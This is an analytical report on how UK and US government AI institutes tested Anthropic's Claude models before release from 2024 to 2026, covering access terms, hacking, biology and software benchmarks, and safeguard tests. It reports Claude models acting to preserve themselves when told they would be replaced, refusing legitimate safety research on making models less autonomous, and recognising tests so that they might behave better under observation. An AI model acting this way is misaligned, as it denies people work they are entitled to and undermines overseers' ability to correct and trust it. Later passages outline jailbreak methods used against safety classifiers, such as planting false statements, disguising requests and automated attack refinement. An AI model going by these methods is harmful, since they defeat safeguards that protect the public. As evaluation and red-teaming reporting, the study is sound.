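The importance of the missing version can also be exaggerated. UK AISI's results from May had shown that simple tricks could easily get past a model's refusals, and testers who know such tricks don't strictly need the developer to remove the refusals. But this workaround uses up days in a short testing window, and the new model was somewhat harder to trick, or at least refused more readily. It turned down 96.4% of the toxic requests in one standard set, against 92.0% for Opus. Anthropic conceded that its own workaround might understate the model's abilities, because a model trained to be harmless may hedge an answer even when it gives one. UK AISI would have had the same problem with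 less knowledge of the model. Its test could therefore have established that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was dangerous in some respect, but a reassuring result would have been much weaker evidence that it was safe.

UK AISI did not complain in public about the access it got, but this is weak evidence that the access was adequate, because officials had concluded from the quarrel over weights that they should stay on good terms with the companies. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving said, and he thought a purely voluntary system made this hard to avoid.

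### What Seoul required Anthropic to disclose

On 21 May 2024, a month before the launch, the British and South Korean governments announced at the follow-up summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are written as undertakings by named companies, unlike the Bletchley Park texts. They are voluntary, and the companies may change their approach if they explain why in public.

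The companies' main commitment at Seoul was to publish a safety framework setting out which risks would be intolerable and what they would do about them. The text is much weaker on the role of governments than the speeches of 2023. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies must assess risks before deployment and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments. No company promises to give any government a model. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic is the United States. Britain, the co-host, has no special standing with American developers, although UK AISI could count as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government considers appropriate. The UK government presented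 the commitments as building on the Bletchley Park agreements, so British ministers evidently did not think that Seoul had replaced them.

In the eighth and last paragraph, on disclosure, companies undertake to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models. A company that involves no government can therefore comply by saying so, and one that openly declines to be tested does better under this paragraph than one that leaves readers guessing. The eighth paragraph has no exception of its own. Under the seventh, companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details, but they should still share it with trusted parties, including their home governments.

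In June, Anthropic named UK AISI as the tester, said the test took place before deployment and disclosed where the results had gone. This answers the paragraph's "if at all" but barely answers its "how", because Anthropic said nothing about the test's duration, depth or subjects. A lenient but reasonable reading is that the paragraph concerns a company's general process and does not require a report on every model. That reading makes it a much weaker check on individual releases.

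In the addendum, Anthropic also listed its commitments to the White House, to the G7 group of rich democracies and at Seoul, and described them as commitments "to do targeted testing prior to any major model release". Bletchley Park is not on the list, and the description does not require a government to do the testing. Anthropic therefore did not present its first confirmed UK test as an obligation, even in the document that reported it. This fits its silence on the testing agreement in November 2023, and makes it a little more likely that the company never regarded the spoken promise as its own. However, TIME reported that Sunak had got the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree to pre-release access when they met in Downing Street in May 2023, and that the companies had negotiated the wording "early or priority access" with his staff.

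### The American agreement of August 2024

In June the US institute had received only the test results, which the UK institute shared under a memorandum the two governments signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

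US AISI announced its own memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also provide for joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. Access after release is also useful because testers can take longer and can try methods that users have invented in the meantime.

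Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda have no legal force. Anthropic could presumably have walked away and suffered only embarrassment. Even so, this was a much firmer basis for access than anything published about Britain, because Anthropic had signed a document about pre-release access with a named government body, and Clark publicly welcomed it on the company's behalf. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* judged that the agreements went further than companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, because they let the government review the models themselves. The phrase "major new models" also has no end date, whereas officials at Bletchley Park had spoken mostly of the next generation.

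UK AISI had only a supporting role. US AISI planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British partner, but the announcement did not give UK AISI a right to receive models. If Anthropic gave a model only to US AISI, UK AISI would depend on what US AISI chose to share, and the April memorandum's reference to contracts means that Anthropic's terms could limit even that. UK AISI also had arrangements with developers, since the joint report of November mentions both institutes' "agreements with leading AI companies", but nobody announced a British counterpart to the August memorandum. Clark wrote on X that the American work would "build on earlier work" with UK AISI, by which he meant the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

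The text of the memorandum between Anthropic and US AISI does not appear to be public; NIST published only an announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot check what counts as a major new model, how long before launch the institute should receive it, whether Anthropic may decline in a particular case, or whether the institute was entitled to versions without safeguards. NIST (2026) wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently supplied such versions, but its 2024 announcement does not mention them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two sides have since renegotiated the memorandum, so the 2024 text would no longer show the current terms.

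The secrecy has extended to later American rules. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, used the freedom of information law to request the complete text of a newer framework for reviewing models before release (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued in September 2026, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government had built its powers over frontier models "almost entirely in secret".

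## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: the joint UK and US evaluation

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the US institute announced its agreement with the company. Both institutes had tested the model before its release. They published their results on 19 November in a technical report of nearly 50 pages, so outsiders know far more about this test than about the British one in June. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was also the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

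Anthropic kept the old name but presented the upgrade as a clear advance. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the model solved 49.0% of the problems in a standard test of repairing real software, up from 33.4% for the June version and more than any publicly available rival. The upgrade also added computer use, the ability to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The spoken promise of 2023 applied to this upgrade if it covered any upgrade of an existing model.

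### From access to publication

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Staff first gave the model practice tasks and read its attempts, looking for faults in the set-up that might have limited its performance. They corrected the instructions and software, ran the full tests, and wrote up the results. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model.

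US AISI and UK AISI write that they had "a limited period of access". They do not say how many days this was or how long before the launch Anthropic received the findings. If US AISI got the model only after its agreement became public on 29 August, it had at most 54 days, and probably far fewer. The joint evaluation included a lot of automated testing and a little manual work, so two to four weeks is a reasonable guess, based on the times UK AISI gives for each stage.

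The evaluation shows some signs of hurry. UK AISI ran some of its software tasks fewer times than intended, and it may have recorded a few technical breakdowns as failures by the model. It also repaired a small number of severe errors in its hacking tests after it had run the full set. The report gives two release dates for the model, 10 October in one place and 22 October, the correct date, in another.

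The access was deeper than in June in at least one respect, because US AISI had a helpful-only version of the new model, which the public never got. It used this version to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst of them. The institutes don't mention using it for anything else, and they don't say whether UK AISI had it too. So it is unclear whether anyone used it to measure the model's abilities, which is its most important purpose.

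### How a hacking score comes about

US AISI tested the model's hacking ability with Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Teams in these competitions race to find a "flag", usually a random string of text hidden somewhere in a target system. The fastest human team solved one of the easier challenges, "skilift", in five minutes.

To test a model on this challenge, the testers' software sends it a task description, a list of available tools and a record of what it has tried so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command on an isolated machine, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model submits the correct flag or has used 100 messages. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. On skilift, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded four times, the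 June version seven times, OpenAI's GPT-4o nine times and OpenAI's o1-preview all ten times.

US AISI calculated two scores from these attempts. The first, Pass@10, counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so all four models get full credit for skilift. This is a sensible way to score hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) by this measure, and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%).

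The second score is the average success rate over all attempts. On this score, skilift adds only 0.4 to the upgraded Sonnet's total, and the model averages 26.5% over the 40 challenges, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The institutes calculated the standard error from how much a model's results varied between tasks. It indicates roughly how far the average might have moved with a different set of 40 challenges. The June Sonnet averaged 25.3% and o1-preview 25.8%, so the differences are too small to show which of the three models was better.

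None of the four models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Allowing more messages would probably not have helped much, since halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point.

UK AISI chose its own set of 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers to those in training. The experts also rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. On the 14 tasks at "apprentice" level (one to three years' experience), the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% in ten attempts and the June version 29%. NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives this comparison as a key finding. But the upgraded model solved five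 tasks and the June version four, a difference of one task. The standard error on the higher score is about 13 percentage points by the institutes' formula.

The gain was larger on 17 easier tasks that involved exploiting a weakness in a system. The upgraded Sonnet solved 82% of them and the June version 59%. Every model failed the same three tasks, which were at the level of an experienced practitioner or above.

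UK AISI's staff also worked alongside the model on three tasks that it had failed alone, to see how much help it needed. On one, it regularly found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the remaining one even with hints. On another, it could not write a working attack even after staff told it which approach to take and gave it part of the code. On the third, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. I expect these trials to matter more to a security official than a difference of one task, because they bear directly on whether a person and the model together could do what neither could do alone.

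UK AISI did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access), the writing of malicious code, or knowledge of critical infrastructure. It also gave no figures for o1-preview, so its "best reference model" was always the June Sonnet or GPT-4o.

All these scores date from 2024, and later models have far surpassed them. UK AISI found that by late 2025, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also found that one model had completed tasks that normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

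### Biology: one institute's results

Both institutes tested the model's biological capabilities, but only US AISI published its results. UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its own "at this time" and gave no reason, though it was probably because the subject is sensitive.

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose five of the eight groups of questions for its main test, 1,166 questions in all:

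- 600 on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences
- 244 on tables in research papers
- 181 on figures in research papers
- 108 on laboratory procedures and how to fix them when they go wrong
- 33 on planning the steps for copying and combining pieces of DNA

The score was the share of correct answers. Models had to answer every question, but the PhD-level experts who provided the human comparison could skip questions. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the experts partial credit for each skipped question, equal to the chance of guessing the answer correctly.

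For the questions on sequences and on combining DNA, US AISI let the models write and run programs with standard biology software, because the human experts had also had tools. With the software, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences. It roughly matched them on tables and did significantly worse on the other three groups of questions. Without the software, it also did worse than the experts on sequences. US AISI published the exact scores and their standard errors only as charts. NIST described the model's performance without tools as comparable to that of the other models.

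If testers had only asked the model questions, without giving it tools, they would have concluded that it was worse than an expert at the sequence work, even though any user could have given it the same free software.

But the test provides little evidence about weapons, because US AISI deliberately kept to ordinary research tasks and did not ask about biological weapons or other plainly dangerous work. It also pointed out that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong answers, and that a study of people doing real laboratory work would be better evidence. Matt Clifford had given specialist knowledge of extreme threats as a reason for government testing, but the published biology results do not draw on it, since Anthropic or anyone else could have run the same public test. If the institutes contributed something that only a government could, it is probably in the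 unpublished British findings.

### Software and AI development

The institutes tested software skills partly because a model good at AI research could speed up the development of other models, including ones built to cause harm. US AISI used nine tasks from a public collection called MLAgentBench. Each task gives the model a machine-learning problem, such as identifying sea creatures in underwater photographs, and a starting solution to make better or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means matching the best recorded human result, or the highest possible score if there is no such record. Each model had five attempts per task.

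UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR's. Each task would take a human expert between a few minutes and 20 hours. Some involved repairing broken servers or faulty programs, and others tested general reasoning, such as finding facts in a collection of documents or working out whether a business activity makes a profit.

The table gives the main scores for hacking and software. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors, included only where the institutes printed them as numbers.

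| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, non-expert level: 29 tasks, solved within ten attempts | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 52% | no figure |
| Hacking, apprentice level: 14 tasks, solved within ten attempts | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 0% | no figure |
| Hacking competitions: 40 tasks, average success | US AISI | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 19.0% ± 5.4 | 25.8% ± 6.5 |
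| Improving machine-learning programs: 9 tasks, average score | US AISI | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 22.5% ± 6.3 | no figure |
| Software engineering, average success | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 48% | no figure |
| Machine learning, average success | UK AISI | 5% | 0% | 0% | no figure |
| General reasoning, average success | UK AISI | 47% | 29% | 35% | no figure |

The upgraded Sonnet has the highest figure in all seven rows, though its lead in the hacking competitions is negligible. TIME reported that the institutes had found it better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might accelerate AI research. That is true of the averages, but US AISI did not consider the improvement over the June version statistically significant. The results also varied a good deal by task. The upgraded model scored 79% on one image-recognition task, compared with 40% for its predecessor, but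 only 10% on making a language model run faster, where its predecessor scored 47%.

The comparison with OpenAI's models is weaker still, because the institutes had deliberately tuned their software mainly to get the best out of the two Claude models. When testing whether a new model is dangerous, it is better to overstate its lead than to miss one. But this tuning makes the table a poor guide to which company had the better product.

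### Safeguards

The safeguard tests produced the clearest findings. Both institutes sent the model harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other illegal activities. They first asked plainly, then used known techniques for getting around refusals.

US AISI used an automated grader to score each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). It had first adjusted the grader to agree reasonably well with its staff on 50 examples. When US AISI asked plainly, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the four techniques it tried, at least half scored 4 or 5.

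UK AISI's main technique got the model to comply with 78% of the requests in a public collection on the first try, and with 98% at least once in five tries. On a private set of questions about crime, which the institute had developed with advice from the Home Office, the figures were 72% and 85%. The technique did not make the model noticeably less capable, since its accuracy on difficult but harmless science questions stayed at about 60%. When the model acted as an agent with simulated tools, a simple technique raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. Staff checked samples of the automated verdicts by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them.

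UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes added that the same was true of other companies' models.

UK AISI had developed its main technique against the June version and used it unchanged on the new model. The technique had worked almost every time on the June version, so the upgrade was somewhat more resistant on the first try. Of two other techniques, one worked better than before and one worked worse. Any changes Anthropic made to its safeguards between June and October had not closed a gap that UK AISI already knew how to exploit. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, and it is not public whether it had told Anthropic about the gap.

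These results don't show that the model would have helped a criminal much. UK AISI's main measure counted an answer as compliant whether or not it was accurate, and US AISI's grader was a language model without an answer key. A model that agrees to help with an attack may still be unable to carry it out, as the three hacking tasks showed.

### Did the findings change the release?

There is no public evidence that the joint testing led to any change or delay. Anthropic's launch post has one sentence about the testing, and its *Model Card Addendum* names both institutes and METR without giving any of their findings. Neither document mentions a change made in response or a delay. Nobody has published the release date Anthropic had planned before the tests, so a short delay could have gone unnoticed.

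Anthropic could also have tightened the safeguards in the last days before launch. NIST refers to "the version of the safeguards" that the institutes tested, and the institutes warn that an updated version of the model might give different results. The addendum describes new safety work, including programs to detect harmful computer use and training to help the model resist malicious users who try to change its intended behaviour, but Anthropic does not connect this work with the institutes. None of the tests in the institutes' published evaluation had the model operate a computer through its screen, the most novel feature of the release, although Anthropic and an outside contractor did test it.

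On ordinary requests, without jailbreaks, the released model was less strict than its predecessor. In one standard test set, it correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4%, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. Anthropic appears to have been trying to reduce unnecessary refusals. These results have little bearing on how well the model resists a determined attacker, but they don't suggest that the institutes' findings led Anthropic to make it stricter.

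Anthropic later showed that it was willing to describe such changes. In its account of work with the two institutes on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, it wrote that their findings had helped it strengthen its defences. It made no similar statement about the October 2024 evaluation, which makes it a little more likely that the evaluation led to no such changes.

In response to the results, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that dangerous abilities and weak safeguards are "a terrible combination". It wrote that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and future versions would be significantly delayed. It asked Congress to give US AISI a formal legal basis so that the institute could continue its work.

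The comparison with a recall is not entirely fair. The institutes had set no pass mark and said their results should not be read as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. The group's main example of a dangerous ability, the model's performance on DNA and protein sequences, came from multiple-choice questions about ordinary research. The model did worse than experts in most of the published biology tests. Anthropic's own tests had also found no ability that called for the stricter precautions in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holding the upgrade back would have done very little to protect the public, because the June version was already on sale, was about as good at most of the hacking tasks, and was at least as easy to manipulate with UK AISI's main technique.

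That defence works only while models are not very capable. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a company can use the same argument for each release, and weak safeguards will stay in place until the company releases a model for which they matter. The tests could not establish exactly when that would happen. The institutes expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards, and UK AISI's Geoffrey Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

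Anthropic deserves some credit for the publication. Four weeks after the company put the model on sale, the report made public that the model's safeguards were easy to get around. The next joint evaluation by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), of OpenAI's o1, covered the other three areas but not safeguards.

Anthropic kept its 2023 promise for the upgraded Sonnet, however that promise is read, because the US government and the British institute both had the model before the public did. It is less clear whether Anthropic kept it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model announced the same day. Neither Anthropic nor the institutes mention a government test of Haiku, though it was better at repairing software than the Sonnet that UK AISI had tested in June. Besides access, British officials expected companies to act before launch on any risks the institute found. UK AISI found that determined users could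 get around the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic learned of this before the launch, but the company alone decided whether to act on it.

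## Claude releases from February 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, four months after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both institutes had again tested the model before release. Over the following year, government testing became a normal part of the company's larger launches. The public learned much less from this testing than before, because the institutes seem not to have published a joint report like that of November 2024 for any of these models. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own system cards.

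Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the government testing in three sentences. The institutes tested the model in the areas that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy treats as possible sources of catastrophe: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and the ability to act autonomously. Anthropic gave no results, but it wrote that it "drew on this analysis" in choosing the model's AI Safety Level, which it had not said of either government test in 2024. These levels are sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at level 2, its ordinary precautions, and warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need level 3. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes' findings changed the choice of level.

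In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that the institutes had tested the model under its voluntary "Memorandums of Understanding", in the plural. In September 2025 it referred to its "respective agreements" with the two. UK AISI evidently had its own written agreement by then, though it had not been announced.

### The releases compared

Anthropic released nine new Claude models in about a year, ending with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 17 February. The table shows what Anthropic disclosed about government testing of the seven models from 2025. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developers do not want. A snapshot is a copy of a model saved during training. The tests of abilities and misalignment all took place before release, while the work on safeguards continued afterwards.

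| Model | Release | Institutes named | Subject | Version supplied | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | US AISI, UK AISI | Weapons, hacking, autonomy | Not stated | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | US AISI, UK AISI | Weapons, hacking, autonomy; also safeguards | Abilities: not stated. Safeguards: several versions, from unprotected to fully protected | Abilities: none. Safeguards: a general account of weaknesses |
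| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No new test of the model; both institutes for safeguards | Safeguards | As for Opus 4 | As for Opus 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Misalignment | Early snapshot | Short summary |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | None: Anthropic states that no government tested it | None | None | None |
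| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI, UK AISI | Weapons, hacking, safeguards, misalignment | Early snapshot for UK AISI's misalignment tests; otherwise not stated | Short summary of the misalignment tests only |

With Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, Anthropic again included a section on UK AISI's tests in the alignment part of the system card.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a US Department of Energy agency separate from CAISI, also tested Claude models throughout this period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a formal partnership, dating from February 2024, in which the NNSA evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level figures and guidance, and Anthropic publishes no results. The partnership began the month before Claude 3 went on sale, so the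 NNSA may have tested that model for these risks before its release, although Anthropic does not say that it did.

### Models that went untested

Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that it "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" for Claude Opus 4.1. It explained that the model was an incremental improvement on Opus 4 and that it considered the tests from three months earlier still relevant. Anthropic's own results support this. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, against 16 for Opus 4, and did slightly worse on several AI research tasks. An institute that chose models by risk would probably have skipped testing it too.

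The scaling policy requires a new full set of danger tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in training and technique. This rule explains why Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 lightly, but not which models the institutes received. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that model also fell short of the threshold, but UK AISI tested it anyway. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on many evaluations, so Anthropic may have offered the institute the models it considered real advances.

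Anthropic gave a different reason for not having a government test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. Its *System Card* (2025) says Haiku is "not considered a frontier model". This fits the 2023 chair's summary from Bletchley Park, which referred to frontier models. But small models catch up quickly. On a set of difficult software repairs, Haiku 4.5 succeeded 36.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which had been one of Anthropic's two newest models five months earlier. The comparison was more mixed in dangerous subjects. Haiku scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one long virology task (0.76 against 0.60) but far lower on another (0.17 against 0.58), and it solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.

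Skipping a small model is reasonable if governments have already examined a larger one that can do the same things. For Haiku, the obvious candidate is Sonnet 4, but it's unclear whether anyone in government tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models says, in its passage on outside assessments, that both institutes tested Opus 4. That passage doesn't mention Sonnet 4, though the institutes may still have had access to it.

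Testing Opus 4 gave the institutes a fair idea of the upper limit of Sonnet 4's abilities, because Opus 4 was generally the stronger model, although each solved 22 of 39 public hacking challenges. The institutes would have learned much less about how easily Sonnet 4 could be misused. Anthropic released Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 3, with new protections aimed mainly at biological weapons, but released Sonnet 4 at Level 2 without them, so findings about Opus 4's defences would not have applied to Sonnet 4.

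Still, Anthropic now stated when no government had tested a model and explained why, as the Seoul commitments ask. The Claude 3 model card of March 2024 did not say whether any government had tested the model.

### Eight days with an unfinished model

UK AISI got its snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, at most eight days before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had sent summaries of their early findings "on fairly short notice". UK AISI called its work a preliminary exploration.

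Its staff put the model into invented situations in which it discovered or was told that another model would replace it. An automated judge then counted how often it acted to preserve itself. Sonnet 4 did so 1.9 times as often as Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often. When Sonnet 4.5 did act to preserve itself, it usually gave other reasons, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate, and it often admitted a conflict of interest.

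Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. In 16.6% of its outputs, the model remarked without prompting that it was being tested, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found fewer cases of deception than in earlier models, but wrote that it could not rule out test awareness as the explanation. UK AISI didn't go that far in its summary, but it wrote that test awareness would become an increasingly important part of such testing.

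UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days. Anthropic corrected the already published system card on 24 November, so the model launched within eleven days of the start of testing. This time the institute focused on one risk, that the model would secretly sabotage AI safety research when an AI company used it to write code for that research. UK AISI found no case of this in either Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, although both models often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, including research on making models less autonomous.

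The institute also examined again whether the model knew it was in a test. Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. The rates were 12.7% against 26.5% when the models answered directly, and 17.1% against 36.3% when they reasoned first. But when UK AISI asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was two to three percentage points more accurate. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 differ from those in September because UK AISI used different scenarios, and it had warned then that such figures are good only for comparing models in the same test. UK AISI concluded that it had "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage, based on a limited set of scenarios and no tests of other routes to harm.

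The institute's own standards allow up to two weeks for the automated tests alone, so in eight days it could hardly have done more than a first round of testing on either model.

UK AISI also tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that differed slightly from the released model. Anthropic reported that the final model refused somewhat fewer harmless requests than the snapshot and mentioned being in a test somewhat more often. The company saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage and expected that UK AISI would have reached the same result with the final model. That is probably right, but readers have only Anthropic's word that the test still applied. Early testing usually means testing an unfinished model, but it leaves plenty of time to act on the findings. In this case, UK AISI received an unfinished model only days before the launch.

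Anthropic reported no changes resulting from either summary. Both times, it wrote that the institute's findings matched its own impression. This agreement has some value, because an outside team with its own scenarios might have found something Anthropic had missed, but it gives no reason to think the releases would have gone differently without the tests.

### From fifty pages to a few sentences

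The institutes published their methods for the 2024 joint evaluation in such detail that US AISI (2024) included the instructions for its automated grader. By contrast, UK AISI's summary takes up about one page of the 153-page system card for Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes CAISI's test on biological threats, and names all four subjects that the institutes covered, in only a few sentences.

In two sentences on the biology test, Anthropic says that CAISI had the model for one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous help out of a model. The testers assessed whether it could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and come up with new ideas for biological threats. CAISI probably had deep access, because Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that biological red-teaming used a helpful-only model from an earlier snapshot. The card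 does not report CAISI's findings.

Immediately before this, Anthropic reports a very similar exercise by a private biosecurity expert, who spent two days with the model. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced some ideas for enhanced biological threats that the expert judged credible, and it made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. Since Anthropic was willing to publish that, it probably wasn't hiding CAISI's result to protect its reputation. More likely, the result was left out because of the government or the sensitivity of the subject.

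The gap is still unfortunate, because this was the subject on which Anthropic was least certain. It had to decide whether Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one, which would have called for stricter precautions than level 3. It concluded that the model could not, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would like. One reason it gave was that restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attempt this and what they would need. Governments have much of that information. CAISI's finding may well have been among the best evidence anyone had on the model, but the public does not know whether it supported Anthropic's conclusion.

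By then both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and UK AISI had replaced it with "security". The pattern of publication fits that shift towards security. A security body most needs to keep results on weapons and hacking confidential. The published results concerned misalignment, where a summary gives an attacker little to work with. UK AISI continued to study misalignment after the name change, and that work accounts for nearly everything the public learned from government tests of new Claude models in 2025.

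The pace of releases is another likely reason. The institutes took four weeks after the October 2024 launch to publish their report, and in autumn 2025 Anthropic released three models in about two months. A full report on each would have taken up staff whom the institutes needed for the next test. But neither secrecy nor haste explains why so many basic facts are missing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, Anthropic did not say how long the institutes had the model or which version they used to measure its abilities, and neither fact seems useful to a terrorist. The institutes share the blame, because they could have pressed for those details or published them.

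Anthropic gave the institutes more to read than it gave the public. Before it settled the safety level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote an internal report on the model's dangerous abilities and sent copies to both institutes and METR for feedback. Anthropic wrote in the system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 that the institutes "will also receive" a "minimally redacted" copy of the report. This wording suggests that the copy arrived only after the decision to release each model, when feedback could help only with the next one.

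### Attacks on the safeguards of Opus 4 and 4.1

The most in-depth work of the period was on the defences around the models. Anthropic described this work in September 2025, four months after it launched Opus 4.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, so it moved to level 3 as a precaution. An important part of the new protection was Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that monitor the exchange between user and model and are meant to catch jailbreaks. They appeared to work well against simple requests. When Anthropic put its standard harmful biology questions to Opus 4 again with the level 3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer.

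In October 2024, UK AISI had shown that a single technique could get the upgraded Sonnet to comply with nearly any harmful request, given a few tries. Such a technique, called a universal jailbreak, is the worst kind of failure for a safeguard because anyone who learns it can reuse it. Anthropic asked the institutes to look for weaknesses of this sort in several early versions of the classifiers before release, and kept giving them newer versions afterwards.

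The institutes received a good deal more than the near-final model of June 2024:

- prototypes of safeguards that had not yet gone live
- models with no protection, partial protection and full protection
- helpful-only models
- descriptions of how the safeguards were built and of weaknesses already known
- the detailed content rules, including which requests were prohibited
- the classifiers' scores as the testers worked

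Each of these helps testers find weaknesses faster. A tester can develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it as Anthropic adds layers of defence one at a time, to see which layer stops it. Testers can also compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only model, which never refuses. If the jailbroken model's answers are much worse, the attack is less dangerous than it looks. The scores may matter most, because they show whether a small change made a message look more or less suspicious. This lets a tester improve an attack step by step, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked the message.

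The testers found several weaknesses. They got past early classifiers by planting false statements in the text. They disguised harmful requests and answers so that the classifiers did not recognise them, or scattered harmful material through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces. They also built automated systems that refined weak attacks until they worked, and one of these systems had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak.

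Anthropic patched the weakness to false statements and improved its filters and its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak led it to "fundamentally restructure" the design of its safeguards, because it concluded that a patch would stop that attack but leave similar ones open. When it published the account, it was still using the automatically refined jailbreak to improve its defences. This was the clearest case in the record up to then of government testers prompting a change at Anthropic.

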